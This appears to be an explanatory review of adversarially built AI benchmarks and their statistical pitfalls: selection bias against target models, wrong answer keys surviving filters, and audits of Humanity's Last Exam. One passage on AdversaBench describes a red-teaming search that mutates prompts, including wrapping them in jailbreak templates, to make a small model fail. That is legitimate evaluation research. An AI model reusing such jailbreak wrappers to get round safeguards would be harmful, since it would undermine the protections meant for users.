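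The exact guarantee holds only for the original algorithm. To save computation, Lundy and colleagues recalculate the bounds only when the pool of combinations has grown by half, so the intervals are slightly too narrow between updates. This seems to have done little harm. They asked at least 200 questions in total on each of the top combinations, and for the hundred highest-ranked in DyVal, every new measurement fell inside the original interval.

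The target was GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, with its reasoning switched off. It failed more than 99% of the time on the ten hardest combinations, and the top five were all arithmetic problems with nine or ten levels of nesting. Lundy and colleagues counted unreadable answers as correct so that formatting mistakes would not steer the search. They also ran a search that divided the error rate by a measure of the problem's complexity. This search found mostly shallow problems, and only six of its hundred hardest combinations were also on the first list. Whoever chooses the measure therefore strongly influences which weaknesses a model appears to have.

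The certificate accounts only for chance. If a bug in the question generator produced wrong answer keys for one combination, the model would "fail" there almost every time, and QuickScope would certify the combination with the same confidence. The certificate also applies only to the model as tested, not to the same model with reasoning switched on.

### Questions meant to stump strong models

Language models often write broken test questions, especially when they try to write hard ones. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had six models write questions in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. A panel of ten models, including some that had written questions, answered them (one part of the study used larger groups). About a quarter of the 16,669 questions were adversarial, meaning harder or on edge cases, "but still precise and unambiguous".

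Zheng and colleagues measured how far the strongest models' accuracy fell from the standard questions to the adversarial ones. The largest drop was 62 percentage points, on questions that Alibaba's model Qwen3-Next wrote in Chinese about beliefs. Results were very different for questions written by other models or on other subjects.

Before these scores were computed, automatic checks and a grader model removed questions that were ambiguous, broke the rules or had a wrong answer key. According to the published counts, this filter removed 8% of the standard questions and 19% of the adversarial ones. It removed 4% of the questions that the models writing them labelled easiest, and 20% of those labelled hardest. So a generator rewarded for every question a strong model fails will also be rewarded for many bad questions, unless they are removed first. Of the six models that wrote questions, Qwen3-Next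 had the highest removal rate, at 14%, and GPT-5 mini had the lowest, at 3.5%.

Zheng and colleagues also computed each question's discrimination, the correlation between answering it correctly and doing well on the other questions. A question discriminates poorly if strong and weak models both fail it, or if models fail it at random. Models that wrote more broken questions tended to have lower discrimination even among their questions that survived the filter (r = −0.62). But this result rests on six models, and without GPT-5 mini the correlation is about −0.15. A model's skill at answering questions was only loosely related to its skill at writing them (ρ = 0.37).

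Two human raters read 146 of the questions and found fewer flaws than the filter did. At least one rater found a fatal flaw in five questions. The published agreement rate of 97.3% means that they disagreed on four questions, so both found a flaw in only one of the five.

### AdversaBench: a failure for every seed

With a weak target and several attempts, a search can succeed every time. Khandelwal (2026), in *AdversaBench*, wrote 45 starting prompts, or seeds, to test reasoning, following instructions and using tools. Each came with a description of the correct behaviour. The target was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and the generator, Llama 3.3 70B, altered each seed in one of five ways:

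- rephrasing it;
- adding a misleading constraint;
- presenting the task through a hostile persona;
- adding conflicting requirements;
- wrapping it in a jailbreak template, a standard text for getting round a model's rules.

Three models graded each answer. If they disagreed, GPT-4o mini decided. If the answer passed, the generator tried again, for up to five attempts in total. All 45 seeds ended in a confirmed failure.

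If the seeds were a random sample, a result of 45 out of 45 would give 95% confidence that this search finds something its graders call a failure on at least 93% of such seeds. It would not show that the model fails on nearly every attempt. With five independent attempts per seed, a model that failed 60% of the time on each attempt would have about a 63% chance of failing at least once on every one of the 45 seeds. Yield also can't distinguish between two models that both reach 100%, however different they are. Khandelwal describes the result as "by design" because the target was deliberately weak, and recommends reporting the number of attempts as well. Instruction-following seeds took 2.4 attempts on average and the others 1.1. In the pilot study, the first attempt found a failure on 22 of the 30 seeds, or 73%, which is more informative about the model than the final 100%.

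Even the 73% is hard to interpret, because Khandelwal reports no results for the unaltered seeds. Llama 3.1 8B may have failed many of those too, in which case the alterations added little.

Some of the answers counted as failures may have been acceptable. One seed asks for a summary in exactly three sentences "but also provide a detailed explanation", and its description of correct behaviour gives priority to the three sentences. The target wrote several paragraphs. Two graders failed it, one passed it, and GPT-4o mini confirmed the failure. Another author could equally have given priority to the detailed explanation. The alterations can create the same problem in a sound seed, because they add constraints but leave the description of correct behaviour unchanged. A model could then lose the mark for obeying a new constraint. Jia and Liang's experiment included a check for such contradictions,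 but Khandelwal describes none and had nobody else check the 45 descriptions.

The panel offers less protection than one might expect from four graders. Llama 3.3 70B was both the generator and one of the three graders, and GPT-4o mini, the tiebreaker, also took over as generator when the first attempt failed. On the pilot seeds, pairs of graders agreed 80–87% of the time, but this was no more than chance would produce among graders that almost always vote "fail". The counts cover only one answer per seed, evidently the one that ended the search, so they don't show how often the panel would fail a good answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives a reason to worry about this, since the usual checks on graders overlook how much attacks can distort the answers being graded.

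Khandelwal also gave 15 of the successful prompts to Llama 3.3 70B and reports, from a preliminary reading, that a substantial share worked there too, but gives no figure. The search may have found a weakness that small and large models share, or some of the prompts may be impossible to satisfy. The prompts that transferred best made ambiguous or conflicting demands, and a model of any size would fail if no answer could satisfy them.

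## Filtering a test against one model: the 2021 experiment on fairness

A test-maker can make an existing test harder by keeping only the items that a strong model fails. Suppose models A and B each score 80% on 1,000 items. Both models always fail 100 of these items, and each answers each of the other 900 correctly with probability 8/9. The test-maker runs A once and keeps the about 200 items it fails, which are the 100 that both models always fail and, on average, 100 of the others.

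B fails the impossible items again and answers about 89 of the other 100 correctly, so it scores about 44% on the new test. A's score depends on why it failed those other 100 items. If it failed them by chance, it also scores about 44%. If it fails the same items every time, it scores 0%. If it always fails half of them and failed the other half by chance, it scores about 22%.

The fall from 80% to 44% is a selection effect that both models share, and the test-maker intended it: impossible items now make up half the test instead of a tenth. Any drop below 44% is a penalty that applies only to A, although the two models are equally good. The penalty is largest if the test-maker reuses A's first run instead of testing A again, since A then scores 0% whatever the reason for its failures.

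### How AFLite removes the easy items

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured both effects in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, using a filter called AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering). *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced AFLite to remove items that a model can answer from accidental patterns in the data. SNLI, a test of whether a model can tell if one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither, has such patterns. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on the second sentence alone, and it chose the right answer 72% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing.

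On MNLI, a similar test with more varied texts, Phang and colleagues ran the filter as follows:

1. They trained the target model on a tenth of the training items, then used it to turn each remaining item into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
2. The program drew 50,000 training items at random and fitted a simple classifier, which predicts the answer from the embedding. It did this 64 times with different draws.
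3. It gave each item a predictability score, the share of classifiers that got it right. (For a training item, only the classifiers that had not learned from it counted.)
4. It removed every test item with a score of at least 0.75, meaning that 48 or more of the 64 classifiers were right, and up to 10,000 of the most predictable training items.
5. It went back to step 2 with the remaining items, and stopped when too few training items reached the threshold.

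The original version filtered training and test items together, so the models also learned from different data. Phang and colleagues kept the models' training the same, which meant any change in score came from the choice of test items.

AFLite needs white-box access because it uses the target model's embeddings rather than its final answers. The copy of the model that later takes the test is trained separately. In the worked example, this corresponds to giving A a second run, so the extra penalty comes only from weaknesses that the two copies share.

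Le Bras and colleagues had already filtered SNLI with three different target models, using the original version:

| Who answers | No filter | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 88.7% | 61.5% | 54.2% | 51.9% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 74.7% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 62.6% |
| People | 88.1% | 82.3% | 80.3% | 77.8% |

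Every filter lowered every model's score, and filtering with a stronger model lowered scores more. There is also slight evidence that filtering penalizes the target model more than other models. RoBERTa led BERT by 1.3 points on the full test, by 9.6 after filtering with BERT, and by 5.6 after filtering with RoBERTa. But the three models' ranking never changed, and three models are too few to show whether a filter is fair.

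### Eighteen models, each filtered against all the others

Phang and colleagues used 18 models with between 18 million and 1.5 billion parameters, all small by today's standards. They used each in turn as the target model, then evaluated all 18 on each resulting test. They repeated this on four datasets: MNLI, SNLI, and two sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. The results were averaged over three training runs and three runs of the filter.

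Filtering made the tests much harder. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% after it was filtered with the strongest target model, a large version of DeBERTa. SNLI scores also fell almost to chance. Cosmos QA and SocialIQA scores fell less, perhaps because the models had not mastered those tests, so the classifiers found fewer easy items to remove. The first round of filtering alone usually removed more than half the items.

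On three of the datasets, though, the weakest models did slightly better as the target model got stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models rely on crude rules of thumb. A filter based on a weak model would keep the items on which those rules fail. A stronger model gets many of those items right, so a filter based on it would remove them.

The rankings also depended on the target model. On MNLI and SNLI, strong filters scrambled the order of the models. On the other two datasets, the stronger models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order changed from filter to filter.

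The clearest sign of unfairness was that nearly every model ranked lower on the test filtered against that model than on the full test, typically by several places. No model ranked higher, and the only ones that did not fall were the weakest, which had little or no room to fall.

### Items on which people disagree

A filter that selects items that are hard for a model will also select items with a doubtful answer. Five people had labelled each test item in MNLI and SNLI, and an item needed at least three matching labels to be accepted. On average, 88.5% of the labels on an MNLI item agreed. Among the items that remained after filtering, agreement was 87.2% with the weakest target model and 73.2% with the strongest. Agreement on an accepted item cannot be lower than 60%, so the drop from 88.5% to 73.2% is more than half of the largest possible drop. On SNLI, agreement fell by almost the same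 amount, from 88.1% to 73.2%. Agreement was about 90% on the items that the filter removed in its first round, whichever model it used.

Phang and colleagues could not say whether the remaining items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They think such items still have some value, because people can have good reasons to disagree. But a score that gives credit only for the majority's answer marks the other answer wrong even when the vote was three to two. They suggest collecting more labels for these items and asking models to predict how people's answers divide. Bad labels don't explain all the failures, though. If 73% of individual labels match the majority's, people still do far better on these items than models that score 35–45%.

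### Questions that people wrote to fool a model

A test-maker can also ask people to write new items while a target model answers them live, instead of filtering old ones. Nie, Williams and colleagues used this method to build ANLI, described in *Adversarial NLI* (2019). A crowdworker received a short passage and one of three labels, and wrote a sentence whose relation to the passage fit the label. If the model gave the right label, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. When the model was wrong, two other people checked the label, and a third settled any disagreement.

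One passage explains that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, while ranged weapons act at a distance. The worker wrote that melee weapons "are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", which contradicts the passage, but the model labelled it as implied. Two of the three checkers agreed with the worker, and the other thought the passage left the matter open.

Over three rounds, the models' answers differed from the workers' labels on 18.5% of examples. The checkers confirmed the workers' labels in only about half of these apparent failures, or 9.5% of all examples.

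BERT was the target model in the first round, and several copies of RoBERTa, each from a different training run, took turns in the next two. AdversarialQA, which Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, built in the format of SQuAD, has a separate set of questions for each of three target models, again including BERT and RoBERTa. The table shows how these two models did when both had only ordinary training data (for AdversarialQA, the figures are the share of answers that match exactly):

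| Test | Written to fool | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | No model | 86.7% | 90.8% |
| ANLI, round 1 | BERT | 0.0% | 47.6% |
| ANLI, round 2 | RoBERTa | 28.9% | 25.4% |
| ANLI, round 3 | RoBERTa | 28.8% | 22.1% |
| SQuAD | No model | 74.8% | 73.2% |
| AdversarialQA | BERT | 24.4% | 31.3% |
| AdversarialQA | RoBERTa | 17.3% | 16.1% |

In every adversarial set, the model that the writers were trying to fool came second. The lead is small in ANLI's second round and in the last row, so those two results could be due to chance. Still, the choice of target model would largely have determined the winner. A developer with a say in how a test is built could therefore gain an advantage by nominating a rival's model as the target.

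BERT's score is 0.0% by construction, because it was measured on the same copy of the model that the workers fooled. Bartolo and colleagues measured how much of this kind of penalty is due to chance by retraining each of their three target models on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. On the questions that the original copies had failed, the exact-match score rose from 0% to between 10.7% and 19.7%. Part of the penalty was therefore specific to the original copy, but the retrained models still failed most of the questions.

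People also found these questions harder as the target model got stronger. Their F1 score fell from 78.5% on questions written against the weakest model to 73.7% on those written against RoBERTa. Bartolo and colleagues had already discarded between 12% and 17% of the test questions in each set because none of three extra people could give the same answer as the question's author.

Phang and colleagues tested their own models on both datasets. Most scored at chance on ANLI's second and third rounds, but RoBERTa scored well below chance. AdversarialQA gave broadly similar results. The team drew only a cautious conclusion, because just two of their 18 models had been targets, and neither was among the strongest.

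### Noise or unfairness?

Phang and colleagues allow that the rankings may be unstable because of noise rather than bias against any particular model. If a filter leaves only items that are hard for every model, the models guess more, their scores move closer together, and a few lucky answers can change a rank.

Noise must be part of the explanation. If a filter keeps a fifth of the items and a typical score falls from 85% to 40%, the standard error roughly triples. But noise does not explain the results for models tested on items filtered against themselves. Noise would pull ranks towards the middle, so strong models would fall and weak ones would rise, whereas Phang and colleagues saw only falls.

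A much larger set of results points to both explanations. In *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, Li (2026) studied MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Its makers dropped questions that more than half of a panel of eight models answered correctly, and later reviewed the rest. Li had stored MMLU results for five of the eight. On the questions that MMLU-Pro kept, these five lost 1.7 points more than outside models of similar overall accuracy. Llama-2-13b lost 5.4 points more, while Yi-6B, also on the panel, did about a point better than its comparison group.

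Li then checked whether each pair of models ranked in the same order on the kept questions as on all the questions. Among the five panel members and 70 unrelated models, 261 of 2,775 pairs switched places, compared with 16 to 39 for random sets of questions of the same size. Most of these switches involved models that scored close to chance. Among models that scored at least 30% on the kept questions, 7 of 595 pairs switched, no more than with random sets.

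When Li added 79 models derived from the panel's members, 36 of the switches were too large to be due to the sampling of questions. In all 36, the model that lost its lead descended from Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b, and models from that family had held four of the eight votes. The later review also removed questions, so the panel may not have caused the whole effect. It seems that noise reordered the bottom of the ranking, while the choice of panel hurt one family of models.

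### Using several target models, or leaving the target out

Phang and colleagues recommend against judging a test's difficulty by the target model's score. The simplest way to follow this advice is to leave that model out of the comparison. They also suggest filtering with several models at once, which would spread the penalty across those models but take more computation. It would not reduce the number of disputed items, since the problem appeared with every target model they tried.

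Li shows why a larger panel helps. Suppose eight models, including A, vote on each item, and an item stays if fewer than four of them solve it. A's vote matters only when exactly three of the other seven solve the item. The item then stays if A fails it and is removed if A solves it, so A's vote can never raise A's score on the answers used for voting. This holds for any panel and any threshold.

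Taking part lowers a model's score less when the panel is larger. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, it lowered the score by 4.07 points on average in a panel of eight models and by 0.39 points in a panel of 96. On MMLU, the drop was 6.48 points with eight models and 1.03 with 64.

Li also scored the BigCodeBench models on their answers to a reworded version of the same tasks, which had not been used in the vote. With eight models, the penalty fell from 4.05 points to 1.24. In the terms of the worked example, a little under a third of the original penalty came from weaknesses that persisted when the wording changed.

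Leaving the panel's members out of the ranking does not fully solve the problem, because other models from the same lines may share their weaknesses. Li compared eight-model panels that included four models from one line with panels that included only one. The line's other models, which were not on the panels, scored 0.66 points lower on the tasks chosen using four models from their line, a small difference but enough to matter between close competitors. Li advises test-makers to name the panel's members and their lines, publish the members' answers to each item, and report their scores separately from those of other models.

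### AdvScore: checking that people can answer

None of these remedies shows whether an item is hard for a good reason. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, propose a measure called AdvScore, which rewards questions that skilled people answer and skilled models miss. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, which estimates the probability that someone answers a question correctly as

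P = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ)))

Here β is the person's or model's skill, θ is the question's difficulty, and γ measures how sharply the question separates the skilled from the unskilled. If skill equals difficulty, the probability is 0.5. The score for a question is then

AdvScore = μ × (1 + κ) / (1 + δ)

- μ is the probability that a typical skilled person answers correctly, minus the same probability for a typical skilled model. "Skilled" means above the average of one's own group.
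- κ is a bonus for separating the skilled from the unskilled. It works out as 1 − e^(−γ), so it lies between 0 and 1.
- δ measures how much the most skilled people differ in their probability of being right, and is meant to penalise ambiguous questions.

Sung and colleagues also built AdvQA, a set of 182 trivia questions whose writers could see how models answered their drafts. Its averages are μ = 0.17, κ = 0.93 and δ = 0.08, which give a score of about 0.30; the published score, averaged question by question, is 0.31. An older trivia set, TrickMe, scored 0.13. Two other sets, FM2 and Bamboogle, scored −0.07 and −0.21. Both had been written to be hard for models, but by 2024 they were easier for models than for people. Both scores had been negative since 2022, so a test that passes this check needs checking again as models improve.

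The penalty for ambiguity may have little effect. One of the paper's examples is "What is a capital of Georgia?", for which Atlanta and Tbilisi are both correct answers. If people's success on such a question doesn't depend on their skill, γ is close to 0, and the formula gives every expert a probability of 0.5. The experts then don't appear to differ, so δ is 0. The question still scores near zero, but only because μ is also near zero.

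AdvScore also can't detect a penalty on a single model, because it compares people with a typical skilled model. A test could be easy for people, hard for models in general, and still unfairly hard for the model used to choose its items. AdvScore requires answers from many people, including experts, which makes it expensive for specialised subjects.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2021 experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. Li's analysis is recent but relies on stored results, and those for MMLU date from the time of Llama 2. The closest test on newer models is Ovcharov's *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), which filtered 11,990 multiple-choice questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges.

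To remove questions that a model could answer without reading them, Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the four options, in eight random orders, and dropped every item it got right five or more times. With the questions still hidden, Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128 items, below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6, which had played no part in the filtering, scored 51.5%, so removing the items Haiku could guess did not stop a stronger model from guessing.

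Models whose guesses resembled Haiku's tended to lose more from the filter, as one would expect if they shared its weaknesses. The correlation was 0.89 across twelve models, but fell to 0.58 without one model that answered "A" to almost everything.

Haiku's penalty largely disappeared when the models could read the questions. On a sample of 400 kept items, Haiku ranked fifth of 13 models, almost level with the fourth. On 200 removed items, it ranked fourth. But this filter selected items by Haiku's guesses from the options alone. A filter based on Haiku's answers to the full questions, as in the worked example, could lower its rank more. Ovcharov advises test-makers to filter with models from several companies and accept that fewer items will remain.

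## Humanity's Last Exam and Humanity's First Exam: tests built from model failures

Two prominent recent tests include only questions that current models failed. Humanity's Last Exam, from January 2025, has 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge. Humanity's First Exam, from November 2026, has 544 prompts that most people can solve in a minute or two. In both cases people wrote the questions, which were then tested on a panel of target models.

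### How questions entered Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, built the exam with nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics. The two organizations offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), they tested every question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and those without images also on o1-mini and o1-preview. Every model had to get an exact-answer question wrong, but one model was allowed to get a multiple-choice question right, because it could have guessed.

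Contributors submitted more than 70,000 questions, and about 13,000 passed this test. Human reviewers cut those to the 3,000 that Scale AI announced at the launch. The organisers later removed questions that had known errors or that a web search could easily answer, added some replacements, and finalised the exam at 2,500 questions.

On the finished exam, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. The admission rule had largely guaranteed such low scores. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice, and at most one panel model could have answered each of them correctly. The four models could therefore have averaged at most 24% / 4, or 6%, on the answers used for admission. They averaged just under 5% when they answered the questions again.

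Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are partly by design. They attribute the remaining correct answers to randomness in the models' output, and warn that small changes in scores near zero are weak evidence of progress. DeepSeek-R1, which was not used to select the questions, also scored low, with 8.5% on the text-only questions.

The same rule distorts a second result, the models' apparent overconfidence. Models taking the exam also state how confident they are, and at launch their confidence was far higher than their accuracy. The panel models would have looked badly overconfident even if they were not, because the filter kept only questions they failed. If a model is right nine times out of ten when it claims 90% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but the filter keeps only the tenth question, where it claims 90% and is wrong. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the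 official leaderboard, nevertheless treats the gap between confidence and accuracy as strong evidence that all the models make things up.

Scores have since risen a great deal. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* gives a best score of 48.4% in February 2026, by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. That same month, Texas A&M (2026) still told the public that AI systems "consistently fail" the exam. The top score on the official leaderboard is now 54.8%, and Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a separate ranking, put Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% in August. None of these newer models was on the panel. Chance could have raised the old models' scores by a few points on a second run, but it can't explain scores above 50%.

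### Why keeping failures keeps wrong answer keys

If a question's answer key is wrong, a model fails the question whether it gives the correct answer or almost any other. The question therefore passes the filter almost every time, even if it is easy.

Suppose 5% of the exam's 70,000 submissions, or 3,500, had a wrong answer key (the 5% is invented). If nearly all of them passed the model filter, they would make up about 27% of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers. A stronger panel of models would have raised that share by solving more of the questions with correct keys. If that left 7,000 questions in total, half would have wrong keys. This may also be part of the reason people disagreed more about the items that survived a stronger filter in Phang and colleagues' 2021 experiment.

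The prize money also favored questions with wrong answers, since a contributor with a mistaken answer could more easily stump the panel of models than one with a correct answer. Human review was the main safeguard, but reviewers didn't have to verify a solution in full if doing so would take more than five minutes.

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, used one of its agents and outside experts to check the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set of questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers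 are wrong*.

When many models agree on an answer that differs from the key, though, the key is still more often right than wrong. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged cybersecurity test questions on which at least half the models chose the same answer and the key gave another. GPT-5.4 checked about 1,000 of them by searching authoritative sources, and found the key wrong in 23.8% of cases and right in 65.4%. A test-maker can use such agreement to decide which keys to check first, but not to correct them automatically.

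### HLE-Verified: an audit by a model developer

In the largest audit so far, *HLE-Verified* (February 2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues reviewed all 2,500 questions in two stages. In the first stage, outside experts judged each question, its answer and its written solution, several models attempted it eight times each, and in-house experts decided whether it passed. They passed 668 questions unchanged. In the second stage, two independent teams of experts and some models proposed repairs to the faulty questions, and the in-house experts chose the final versions. They repaired 1,143 questions and left 689 as uncertain.

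More than 668 of the original questions may have been usable. Some repairs changed only the written solution, which has no effect on scores. The second stage covered only subjects where the experts could settle the answer, such as mathematics and chemistry, so a humanities question could be labeled uncertain just because the team couldn't check it.

The next table shows accuracy on text-only questions. The last two columns cover only the questions whose wording or answer changed.

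| Model | Whole exam, before | Whole exam, after | Repaired questions, before | Repaired questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
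| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Zhai and colleagues summarise the gains as 7 to 10 points overall (DeepSeek-V3.2 gained slightly more) and 30 to 40 points on the repaired questions. Dividing a model's overall gain by its gain on the repaired questions gives those questions' share of the exam, which is about 26% for five of the seven models. So roughly a quarter of the text questions had a fault that could affect a score, far fewer than the 1,143 repairs suggest.

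After the repairs, every model did better on these questions than on the exam as a whole. Grok 4.1 rose from 8% to 43% on them, compared with 29% overall. This would be expected if many of the questions had entered the exam because their answer keys were wrong, not because they were especially hard. One key placed the cause of a complete oculomotor palsy, a paralysis of a nerve that moves the eye, in the reticular formation. The correct answer is the midbrain, but a model that gave it would have been marked wrong, which would have helped the question qualify for the exam.

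Another correction is easier to dispute. The question concerned speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes tokens and a larger model accepts or rejects each one. A token is accepted with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the larger model's probability for it and q is the draft model's. If the two models are identical, p = q and the acceptance rate is exactly 1. The original answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips compute the two probabilities slightly differently. Zhai and colleagues ruled that the question was about the theory, but the original answer could well be true of real systems.

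The audit may also have overestimated the gains. Repeated failure by strong models could trigger another expert review, and the model that proposed repairs could read earlier models' answers. Both steps make a wrong answer key easier to find when models' answers differ from it than when they match it. The corrected key may therefore be biased towards the models' answers, although experts made the final decisions.

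Zhai and colleagues all work for Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, so the company had an interest in how the exam changed. The results don't obviously favour Qwen. Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points, less than GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek-V3.2, and the order of the models hardly changed, though Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9. Qwen3-Max's two "before" scores are identical to those of Claude Opus 4.5, which may be a copying error.

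### The reply from the exam's makers

Phan and colleagues have responded to the FutureHouse audit in a revision of their paper, but not to HLE-Verified, which came later. They estimate that experts disagree with the answer key on 15.4% of the public questions, and on about 18% of the biology, chemistry and health questions in a new review. They argue that the method of counting explains much of the difference from FutureHouse's result, since their 18% would rise to 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to reject an answer.

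The published rates measure different things: disagreement among experts, conflict with the literature, and any repair to a question or its answer, including its notation. Even the lowest rate is high enough to affect comparisons between the current leading models. If 15% of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 85%, and differences between models near that level will partly reflect which ones happen to give the same wrong answers.

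The makers also maintain a corrected version, HLE-Rolling, which Scale Labs describes as a place for researchers to go once models reach the "noise ceiling" of the original. The September 2026 update also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from a private set. Corrected answer keys raise scores and harder questions lower them, so a change in a model's score between the two versions would be hard to interpret. If "easy" means that current models answer the question correctly, the update repeats the original filtering with newer models.

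### Humanity's First Exam: the same method on easy tasks

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to tasks that people find simple. The Google team started with social-media posts about chatbots making silly mistakes and sorted the errors into 23 skills, such as counting objects or putting words in order, then wrote new prompts, called seeds, for each skill.

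The panel had five models: GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 from Anthropic, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from Google. Each model answered every candidate seed four times. To qualify, a seed needed at least one wrong answer among the 20. It also had to be easy to explain, solvable without special knowledge, and embarrassing for a leading model to get wrong.

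The team then wrote four variants of each seed. One seed shows a sentence in coloured letters and asks for the colour of the second letter in each word. Its variants ask about the third letter of each word in a neon sign, the vowels in a phrase, and the second consonant of each word on a whiteboard. The team also added Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 to the panel, and at least one of the 28 answers to each variant had to be wrong. Later filters removed about two thirds of the prompts.

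| Step | Rule | Families left | Prompts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | At least one failure among five models | – | 321 |
| Variants | Four per seed, each with at least one failure among seven models | 315 | 1,575 |
| Human test | At least three of four people solve the seed | 251 | 1,255 |
| Audit | No fault in the seed, and in at most one variant | 136 | 680 |
| Trimming | Drop one variant per family | 136 | 544 |

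This rule admits a prompt after a single failure by any model. It is much milder than the rule for Humanity's Last Exam, where a single success by any model could keep a question out. If all seven models answered some variant correctly 99% of the time, there would still be about a 25% chance of at least one failure in 28 answers.

The filter still collected bad items. The audit removed 115 of the 251 families that people had found solvable (46%), for faults such as ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys, grading problems, or variants that changed the task. In the human test, people gave 248 wrong answers to the 315 seeds, and the reviewer blamed the prompt or the key for only four of them. The two results are compatible because the audit also covered the variants, which those people never saw. They show that even elementary tasks need a second check after a search for failures.

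### Right at least once, or right every time

Each model answered every prompt six times. Two measures summarise the results. **pass@k** is the chance that at least one of k answers is right, and **pass^k** is the chance that all k are right. If c of the n answers are right, and one draws k of them without replacement,

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is 0 if b is larger than a.

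Take a prompt that a model gets right five times in six. Its pass@1, the ordinary accuracy, is 5/6, or 0.83. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six answers. All 15 contain at least one right answer, so pass@4 is 1. Only five of them leave out the wrong answer, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 0.33. (Multiplying 5/6 by itself four times gives 0.48 instead. The lower figure for this prompt balances out against others with the same true accuracy that happen to score six out of six.)

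Family pass@4 is the chance of at least one right answer among 16, four for each of the four related prompts. Family pass^4 is the chance that all 16 are right, which is the product of the four prompts' pass^4 values. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between these measures the Family Reliability Gap.

The measure is very strict. If the model in the example answers the other three prompts perfectly, it gets 23 of 24 answers right, an accuracy of 96%. Its family pass^4 is still only 0.33, while its family pass@4 is 1, so one mistake produces a gap of 67 points.

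### Results for 18 models

The table shows eight of the 18 models, each at its highest tested reasoning effort.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
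| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Family pass@4 was at least 98.5% for every model, so the gap is close to 100% minus the value in the last column. The gap ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image.

Small differences in accuracy become large differences in family pass^4. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers and 29.4 points behind on families. A company wanting to emphasise its lead would publish the family figure, and its rival would prefer the single-answer figure. The effort setting also matters. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra's family pass^4 fell to 74.3%, below Gemini 4 Neon's 86.8%, which was the highest of any model at that setting.

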